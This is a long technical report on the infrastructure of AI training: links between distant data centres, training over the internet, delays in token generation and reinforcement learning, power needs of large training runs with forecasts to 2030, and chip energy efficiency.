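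Microsoft has built a network for much larger clusters. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, it announced in November 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reports that the Wisconsin site officially began operating only in June 2026. The announcements show that the link exists and that Microsoft intends to train across it, but a completed training run would be stronger evidence.

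Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some repurposed. If this figure counts every strand in a cable separately, as "fibre miles" usually do, it is about a sixth of what Epoch AI's ring would need. Microsoft may be adding much more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Such links can also carry traffic unrelated to training.

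### Training over the public internet

Some smaller companies want to train models on computers that belong to many different owners and communicate over ordinary internet connections. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo makes much smaller runs practical. The company Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens with chips on several continents. The groups of chips trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising, sending each number in 8 bits. Epoch AI judges INTELLECT-1 to be about as capable as a much smaller model from the same period, with 1.5 billion parameters, that took a similar amount of compute to train.

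In DiLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out most home computers for large models. Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each participant only some of the layers. Participants must then exchange data during every training step, but Pluralis compresses this data up to 100-fold. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

As of December 2025, the largest training runs completed over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at most about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Covenant AI was then training a 72-billion-parameter model on Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found. Templar ran at about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so it could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, around a sixtieth of Grok 4's total.

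The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, was fast enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and nobody has shown that a training network could attract similar investment.

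The quality penalty also gets worse with large numbers of participants. A simple extrapolation by Epoch AI suggests that training with 10,000 copies of the model would need six times as much compute as training on one cluster to reach the same quality. Sending fewer bits or only the largest changes reduces traffic further but can also lower quality, and developers have not tested all of these methods together at large scale.

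### The case for a single campus

Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they spread their largest training runs over long distances. A single campus is simpler to run. Every long link can fail, and if the sites exchange gradients at every step, losing one link or site can hold up all the others. Engineers also have to schedule work, save copies of the model and find faults across many places. Asynchronous methods reduce the damage from failures but change how the model learns, and published tests have only used models far smaller than the largest ones.

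Construction is harder too. A developer with 23 sites needs permits, skilled workers and materials in 23 places, and the cable between them crosses several states, each with its own rules. A delay in one permit could leave expensive chips without a connection to the rest of the cluster, even though the fibre itself may be cheap by comparison.

A single campus also leaves more room for new training methods, because any method that works across distant sites will also work in one building. A dispersed cluster could not efficiently run a future method that required chips throughout the cluster to communicate many times per step. However, developers now use more compute for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks, and both are easier to spread across sites.

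Companies still seem to prefer large campuses, judging by what they build. The developer Crusoe, for example, has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming so that it can grow to 10 GW. This preference is little evidence of whether training over long distances works, since a company would choose a single campus, the simpler option, for as long as it could get the power.

### Detecting dispersed training

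Some proposals for regulating AI rely on governments being able to see where large training runs happen. Kryś and colleagues warn that dispersed training could make this harder. A developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below a legal threshold for compute. If the parts synchronised only every half hour or so, their network traffic would be less noticeable. A run spread among many owners would also be harder to shut down.

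The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated for the largest models. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing capacity, and governments could track their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. The sites and the fibre between them would also be hard to hide. Even the smallest data centre in Epoch AI's scenario would draw about 300 MW, nearly as much as the 350 MW that xAI's first Colossus site drew in 2025. Runs over the public internet need no such buildings or cables, but so far they have been far smaller than the runs that most concern regulators.

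## Delay in text generation and reinforcement learning

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. In pretraining, the model learns from text that already exists, so chips can process millions of tokens at once. During generation, the chips must finish a full pass through the model before starting the next token. Adding chips allows more answers to be generated in parallel, but beyond a certain number it doesn't speed up a single answer. This limit also affects reinforcement learning, in which a model generates long attempts at tasks before each update.

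### The floor on time per token

For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory and exchange partial results several times per layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for Epoch AI, combines the two costs in a simple formula:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + size of parameters / (N × memory bandwidth),

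where N is the number of chips that share the model. The chips form a grid, and each exchange passes twice around a row or column of about √N chips, at 1 microsecond per hop. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges.

Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form. It has 80 layers with four exchanges each, or 320 exchanges per token. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second from its main memory.

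| H100s | Reading parameters | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and barely faster on a hundred chips than on eight. Real services are slower than the formula predicts, partly because it omits the fixed time needed to start each exchange. In 2024, the fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips ran this model at about 150 tokens per second.

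With the best number of chips, halving the delay of each hop shortens the time per token by about 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth shortens it by about 21%. If each of the 320 exchanges had to cross a kilometre of fibre, the light's travel time alone would add 1.6 milliseconds to every token.

When a sparse model generates a single answer, the chips read only the active parameters. This advantage shrinks when the model generates many answers at once, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 100 answers will use about 96% of the experts on average.

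As an answer gets longer, the chips have more data to read for each new token, because they must reread the attention mechanism's record of every earlier token, called the KV cache. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, the cache for a 100,000-token text is 36 gigabytes. When more than seven such texts are being generated at once, the chips spend more time reading caches than parameters.

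Providers usually fill the memory with as many answers as will fit, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them. The speed of each answer depends on how long a chip takes to read its entire memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds, which allows about 41 tokens per second for each answer. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of notes on AI hardware, gives about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips and reports that the figure has stayed near 20 milliseconds for many generations of memory. With this cheap method of generation, the speed of each answer has therefore grown much less than memory bandwidth.

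### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity to produce several tokens per pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. It accepts each token with a probability that depends on the probabilities the two models assigned to it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and generates a replacement for the rejected token. This acceptance rule gives the text the same statistical distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

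If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, the average speedup is

speedup = (1 − a^(k+1)) / ((1 − a) × (1 + kc)),

where k is the number of drafted tokens and c is the time the small model takes per token, as a fraction of one pass of the large model. With four drafted tokens, an acceptance rate of 80% and a small model ten times as fast, each cycle yields 3.4 tokens on average and takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary pass. The text appears 2.4 times as fast.

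Erdil uses a more detailed model of H100s to estimate the gain at speeds that make commercial sense. With an acceptance rate of 80%, Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost per million tokens rises only from $6.54 to $7.33. The smaller 70B model speeds up from 69 to 95 tokens per second.

The gain may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where chips often work on many attempts at once. *Speculative Decoding* (2026), a study of how the method performs in practice, notes that the formula may not hold when arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the speed.

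More chips could check larger drafts, including many alternative continuations, but the returns fall quickly. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, proved that the number of tokens gained per pass grows only with the logarithm of the number checked. For large drafts, the best possible result is roughly

tokens per pass = ln(tokens checked) / entropy,

where entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next token is. At the average entropy they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the number of tokens checked adds about one token per pass. It adds about 4.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, whose output is more predictable. The proof treats the uncertainty at each token as independent of the earlier text, which is not true of real language. In their tests, a leading method called EAGLE-3 reached roughly half the theoretical limit, so better drafting could still bring a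 useful gain.

### Specialised chips

A single chip cannot generate tokens for one answer faster than its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For a 16-bit model with 70 billion parameters, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this limit at a few tens of tokens per second, even with the fastest conventional memory. Some companies therefore make chips that hold the parameters in much faster on-chip memory. Groq's chips read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as an H100, but each holds only about 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B would fill more than 600 of them. Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best services on Nvidia chips, because communication delay still took much of the time.

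*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, modelled more recent hardware. It estimated that Llama 3 405B, with 8-bit parameters and generating one answer at a time, could reach 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128. On 128 chips, exchanges between chips take about 0.57 milliseconds of the 1.29 needed for each token, assuming 1.5 microseconds per exchange. If each exchange took 2.4 microseconds, the time measured for 64 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the speed would fall to about 610 tokens per second.

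Davies and colleagues calculate that systems using stacked memory, on-chip memory or chips the size of a silicon wafer could generate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with 128,000 tokens of earlier text. They expect that reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter texts or new methods of generation. Commercial services have already come close to 1,500. mlechner writes in *The Economics of LLM Inference* that OpenAI has offered one of its coding models at 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips.

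### Rounds of reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes the choices in successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, the updated model produces the next set of attempts, so each round has to finish before the next begins. The minimum time is

training time = rounds × (tokens per attempt / tokens per second + update time).

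At 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A thousand rounds would take 11.6 days, even if the updates took no time. Ten times as many chips would allow ten times as many attempts per round but would not shorten the rounds. Generating 1,000 tokens per second would cut the total to 28 hours.

Attempts this long are realistic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, says models trained to reason can need from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer.

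The slowest attempt determines how long a round takes. In a coding task that *Heddle* (2026) measured, the longest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. If the median attempt took 1,000 seconds and the longest took 4,000, a thousand rounds would take 46 days. Most of the chips would be nearly idle towards the end of each round.

One remedy is to divide long attempts into segments and carry unfinished attempts over to the next round. *AgentMath* (2025) reports that this made training 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast. The later segments of a carried-over attempt then come from a newer version of the model than the earlier ones.

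### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Asynchronous training goes further by running generation and updates at the same time on separate groups of chips. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the generating chips never wait for a round to end. The training chips update the model whenever enough finished attempts have arrived. The generating chips then pause, load the new parameters, recalculate the KV cache and continue their unfinished attempts.

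Some of the training data therefore comes from outdated versions of the model, which may make choices that the current version would not. AReaL limits how many versions old the data can be by holding back new attempts when necessary. It also weights each token based on how likely the current model is to choose it, compared with the version that generated it. In tests on mathematics and coding with models of up to 32 billion parameters, AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems with the same number of chips, and the final models were as good or better.

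Some sequential delay remains because of the limit on outdated data. If data can be at most four versions old, no more than about five updates can happen during one long attempt. At best, a thousand updates with 1,000-second attempts would take 2.3 days instead of 11.6 days.

Even that gain would partly disappear if the updates had to be smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same task. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the attempts. In models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. With five times as many updates, each could be only about a fifth as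 large, so the model could safely change by about the same total amount before it needed new data.

When the learning rate was too high, the average score eventually collapsed. Lowering the rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, so a run could improve for a long time and still be unstable. But Song and colleagues used GRPO without extra corrections for outdated data. Results from AReaL suggest that such corrections allow real gains, at least over a limited number of model versions.

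Attempts from an older version of a model can look worse than they are. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that allows training data up to three versions old. Attempts from the current version succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those one version behind. The gap vanished when the analysis compared problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which more often finish after the model has been updated and so count as older. This comparison measures only success rates, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of how much the model learned from the older attempts.

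Finished attempts also age while they wait for the training chips. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures this ageing separately from ageing during generation and filters out some of the surplus attempts. On mathematical problems, its method reached its best result in 2 hours 54 minutes, sooner than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous training.

Overlapping text generation with model updates helps less when one takes much longer than the other. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software problems. Generation took 81.8% of the time, even though it had four times as many chips as the updates. If nothing else changed, running the updates during generation could save at most the other 18.2%. The larger gains in systems such as AReaL come mainly from keeping the generating chips busy while the longest attempts finish.

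### Waiting for tools and tests

AI agents also have to wait for the programs they use. A coding agent may need to start an isolated computer environment, download a project and run its tests before it can write the next token. *RollArt* (2025) found that these interactions lengthened generation by up to 21.3% compared with an ideal system. Failures caused much longer delays. In iterations where environments timed out, the average time rose to 513 seconds, and resetting environments took 78% of the generation time.

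The cause of the delay depends on how the environments are set up. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that lightweight environments spent most of their time on setup and the agent's own actions, while more strongly isolated ones took longer to start. While one attempt waits, chips can work on others, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't shorten the wait. In simulations in *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, working on other attempts helped more when waiting times varied more.

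### Effects on networks and training time

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for fast links between sites, because the model's attempts at a task do not depend on one another. Each site needs to receive only the updated parameters, and it sends back text and scores. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each would take 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and the site could keep generating text while receiving them.

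Long attempts also teach the model little per token, so developers have a reason to run many in parallel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest attempts yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. With more chips, developers can run more attempts and gather more information in each round, but they cannot shorten the attempts.

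As tasks get longer, fewer sequential rounds fit into the same amount of time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling every seven months. If the tokens per attempt grew at the same rate, they would increase tenfold in about two years, and generation would have to be ten times as fast to keep rounds the same length. In 90 days, a developer could run about 78,000 strictly sequential rounds if each attempt took 100,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens per second, but only about 780 if each took a million tokens at 100 tokens per second.

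## How much power large training runs need

Meta needed about 27 MW of electrical capacity to train Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024. Forecasts for the largest training run of 2030 range from 4 to 16 GW, roughly 150 to 600 times as much. Less than half of this power goes to the AI chips. The power of the largest data centres has so far grown about as fast as the forecasts assume, but their owners also use them to run experiments and serve customers.

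### From the chip to the whole site

Estimates start with a chip's rated power, roughly the most it can draw for long periods. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, a US energy research institute. The additional power runs the ordinary processors, memory, network adapters and fans, and the server's power supplies lose some of it as heat. In a cluster of older chips measured in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the AI chips used about two-thirds of the servers' power, the ordinary processors 11% and the power supplies 10%.

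Network switches, storage and management computers outside the servers raise the power needed to about 1,420 watts per H100, based on the factor of 2.03 from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20%, for a total of about 1,700 watts.

Nvidia rates each chip in its newer GB200 NVL72 racks at up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses.

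| Watts per chip, including | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 700 | 1,200 |
| Its share of the server | 1,275 | 1,840 |
| Switches and other computing equipment | 1,420 | 2,090 |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 1,700 | 2,930 |

The three factors multiply to 2.44, so the chips take 41% of the site's power. Cooling and losses take 29%, other parts of the servers 22% and the remaining computing equipment 9%. The estimate is close to the planned power of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. EPRI lists a plan for 400,000 chips of this generation and 1.2 GW, and at 2,930 watts of site power per chip, they would need 1.17 GW.

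Other estimates give the chips a larger share. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts the share at 50–60% of the energy used by large cloud companies' data centres. Much of the difference probably comes from cooling. Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 describes a site at full load, and the average over a year is lower. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues' *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates an average factor of about 1.14 for US sites with AI equipment, which would make the chips' share 50%.

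### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, the chips needed 27 MW of power capacity. The run took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if it lasted 72 days, the chips ran at 41% utilisation.

EPRI gives the length of the run as 90 days. Interruptions explain part of the gap between 72 and 90 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the project, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, with useful training taking up more than 90% of the time. At 90%, 72 days of training would take 80 days. The length of the run affects its energy use but not the 27 MW, which depends only on the number of chips and the power each can draw.

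The power identity gives an average instead of a maximum. Using the 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule estimated for Grok 4,

average power = 4 × 10²⁵ / (6.2 million seconds × 4.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 14 MW.

But the estimate for Grok 4 implies a utilisation of 57%. Correcting for Llama's 41% utilisation raises the result to 20 MW, three-quarters of the 27 MW capacity. Epoch AI assumed the same ratio of average to maximum power for Grok 4. Over 72 days, the Llama run would have used about 35 GWh, a ninth of the estimate for Grok 4.

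This calculation checks that the figures are consistent, but it assumes a value for the power per chip. The first stage of xAI's Colossus site is a more independent test. It had 100,000 H100s and a capacity of about 150 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. At that rate, Llama's cluster would have needed 24 MW.

The same run would need less power on newer chips. Abilene's 400,000 chips have as much computing capacity as about a million H100s, so 6,300 of them could replace Meta's 16,000 H100s. They would fill 88 racks and need about 18 MW, a third less than the original cluster.

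### Capacity and average use

A site needs enough power capacity for all its chips to work at once, even if they rarely do. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an idle H100 at about 100 watts. When the chip goes from idle to full power, demand on the grid rises by 667 watts, including power supply losses. If all the chips in Llama's cluster did this together, demand would jump by 11 MW. Such jumps can happen within a single training step, as chips finish calculating and wait for one another. Meta reports that demand fluctuated by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips changed their power use at the same time.

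A server's average power use over a year also depends on what it does. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers are busy 80% of the time, while servers that answer users' requests will be busy only 20% of the time in 2030, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. An idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server drew all of it, training servers would average 84% of their rated power and the others 36%.

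The figures for serving users are uncertain because they come from conversations with industry experts and few measurements exist. Raising both the busy share and the idle power to 30% would increase the forecast electricity use of all US data centres in 2030 by a fifth, from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours (TWh, or thousands of GWh). The required capacity would stay the same because the number of servers would not change.

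Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use around 50% of the capacity they request from the grid, because of backup equipment and maintenance. Their forecast of 649 TWh a year is an average of 74 GW, which would require grid connections of about 148 GW.

### Why power grows more slowly than compute

In yearly growth rates, the power identity becomes

power growth = compute growth / (efficiency growth × growth in run length).

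In an example from EPRI, compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency by 40% and run length by 26%. Power then grows by a factor of 4 / (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3, a year. The measured power of the largest training runs has grown at a similar rate, averaging 2.2-fold a year since 2018.

Better chips account for most of the efficiency gains. Among nine widely used AI chips, FLOP per joule at full speed improved by 40% a year. Across a larger set of 47 chips, it improved by 26% a year, but that set included many chips that leading developers would not use for training.

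Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double efficiency again, but developers may not get the full benefit, because lower precision can harm the model or reduce utilisation. They can also make this switch only once. EPRI spreads the doubling over five years, which would raise annual efficiency growth from 33% to 52%.

Longer runs have helped too, but run length has less room to grow. Many recent runs lasted about 100 days. At 26% growth a year, they would reach 400 days in six years. According to a 2022 study, no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Epoch AI has since put the limit at roughly nine months.

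These factors also influence one another. A company with more efficient chips might train a larger model instead of using less power. A company that could no longer extend its training runs might accept slower growth in compute instead of building a larger cluster.

### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which also estimated the latency limit, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B, it projected that such a run would need about 6 GW.

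| Change | Effect on power | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 times as much compute | × 5,000 | 135 GW |
| More efficient chips | ÷ 4 | 34 GW |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | ÷ 2 | 17 GW |
| A run of 216 days instead of 72 | ÷ 3 | 5.6 GW |

The assumption about chips is cautious, since improving by 26% a year would produce a fourfold gain in six years. The assumption about run length matters more, because a run that had to finish in 100 days would need 12 GW.

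Such a run would also need about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*. That is about 14 times the capacity of Colossus 2.

### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI uses the growth formula to forecast how much power the largest training run will need, assuming that each year compute grows 3.6- to 4.9-fold, efficiency grows 33–52% and run length grows 10–20%. Across thousands of random combinations drawn from these ranges, the median growth in power was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2- and 2.9-fold.

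The projection starts from a trendline that reaches about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth gives 4 GW at 2.2-fold a year, 9.5 GW at the median rate, and 16 GW at 2.9-fold a year. The low estimate also matches a simple continuation of the historical trend.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) examines machines instead of training runs, using data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The computing speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, and their power demand doubled roughly every 13 months. If both trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need 9 GW and contain 2 million chips costing $200 billion in total. Running for nine months at 40% utilisation, it could perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly the same as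 the run in Epoch AI's projection.

| Forecast | Method | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Scales up the Llama run | 6 GW |
| EPRI, historical trend | Extends the power of the largest runs | 4 GW |
| EPRI, main forecast | Combines compute, efficiency and run length | 4–16 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | Extends the power of the leading supercomputers | 9 GW |

The agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI researchers worked on all of them and used overlapping data. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The forecasts describe how much power developers would want if current trends continued. EPRI does not model whether utilities and builders could supply that power, and says it is unclear whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030.

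### What companies have built so far

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This is 2.3-fold growth a year, near the lower end of EPRI's range. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 suggests that the largest sites have gained about 43% a year in computing capacity per watt, close to the 40% improvement in leading chips.

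Colossus 2's facility power of 1.5 to 1.9 GW is already about twice what the trend of Pilz and colleagues gives for late 2026, and three to four times EPRI's median forecast for the largest training run. But EPRI's forecast is for a single run, and Colossus 2 has several users.

Nesov's inferred figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model allows a fairer comparison with EPRI's forecast. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would need about 380,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites imply that this much computing capacity would need around 430 MW at Abilene or 580 MW at New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips. EPRI's median forecast for that date, about 490 MW, lies between the two. The forecast therefore looks accurate so far, though the size and length of the run are both uncertain.

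Announced plans suggest that site power could grow more slowly after 2026. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 4.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 GW by then. A larger site could still be operating by that date, because Epoch AI counts only projects under construction and some sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years.

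Some companies expected much faster growth. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that by 2027 leading training runs would need 5 GW spread across connected sites, several times the capacity of Colossus 2.

Data centre plans are more reliable when they are further advanced. In 2025, EPRI listed Abilene as a site that should reach 1.2 GW in 2026. By November 2026, Epoch AI put its IT power at 824 MW, or about 1.15 GW for the whole facility. Proposals are much less reliable. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It therefore concludes that customers will use only a quarter of the planned capacity. That may be slightly too low, since sites that miss their targets will still use some power.

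### World totals

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, nearly as much as New York State uses at peak demand. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else on the site. This assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power, so actual use was lower.

The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the agency's totals.

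| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 155 | 465 |
| Other data centres | 330 | 480 |
| Total | 485 | 945 |
| Share of world electricity | 1.5% | 3% |

The 155 TWh used by AI-focused sites is an average of 18 GW, about 60% of Epoch AI's 30 GW. The two figures cover slightly different things, because some AI chips run in ordinary data centres and companies installed many of the chips during the year. Estimates of total data-centre use differ more. S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is 788 TWh worldwide. It includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably accounts for 150 to 200 TWh of the difference, and relies more on assumptions about how much of their capacity data centres use.

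The agency also tracks construction by satellite. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the agency counted 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach 50 GW when they are complete. Epoch AI's database shows a similar total, 20.4 GW of facility power at 99 sites in November 2026. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then covered held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If that share has stayed about the same and the other sites are equally efficient, AI data centres worldwide now have a capacity of roughly 46 GW.

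Data centres of all kinds have about 120 GW of capacity, and the agency expects them to add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. With existing sites included, AI capacity would be well above 100 GW. EPRI reached a similar total in 2025, but it assumed that world AI capacity was 10 GW and would grow by 60–70% a year. If capacity started at Epoch AI's later figure of 30 GW, it would need to grow by 27% a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030.

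### Final runs, experiments and users

The final training runs that produce new models use less than half of AI power. Developers also use power to run experiments, train models they never release and serve users. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving users each took roughly a third of AI power.

Companies divide their AI resources differently between research, training and serving users. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly planned to spend $3 billion on computing to train models, $2 billion to serve users and $1 billion on research. Google reported that training used 40% of its machine learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and serving users took 60%. Facebook reported in 2022 that 10% of its AI power capacity went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to serving users.

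Serving users will probably take a growing share of AI power. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and that its share will fall to 20% by 2030. EPRI suggests the share might change less, because spending more on training can make a model cheaper to run, which gives companies with more users more reason to train.

Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs made up less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. If training and experiments together take two-thirds of a company's AI power, its final runs would take less than a sixth.

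Training Grok 4 used about 0.2% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. But the run's power averaged about 250 MW over 51 days, which would have used most of the 300 MW capacity that Colossus had reached by then. A run of 4 to 16 GW in 2030 would likewise use a large part of one developer's capacity, but at most about a sixth of a world total above 100 GW. The final run mainly determines how much power a developer needs at one site, or at sites with fast links between them, because experiments and users' requests can go to many separate sites.

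## How much more computing a joule can buy

More efficient chips can greatly reduce the power that a training run of a given size needs. A detailed 2023 estimate suggests that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. At the recent rate of improvement, that would take until the late 2030s. But much of the efficiency gain since the H100 has come from using fewer bits for each number, and the number of bits can't fall much further.

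### Energy per operation

A chip's power divided by its speed gives the energy it uses for each operation. For an H100 at full 16-bit speed,

energy per FLOP = 700 watts / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 0.71 picojoules,

where a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

Nvidia's Rubin chip went into full production in 2026. Nvidia gives its speed as 4,000 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 17,500 trillion in 8-bit and 35,000 trillion in 4-bit. Its power is less certain, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to allow higher clock speeds and faster memory.

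| Picojoules per FLOP | H100 | Rubin at 1.8 kW | Rubin at 2.3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 8-bit | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which came out in 2022. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin would be slightly less efficient than the GB200, which uses about 0.49 picojoules per operation. A developer who moves from an H100 to Rubin and also switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets five to seven times as many operations per joule.

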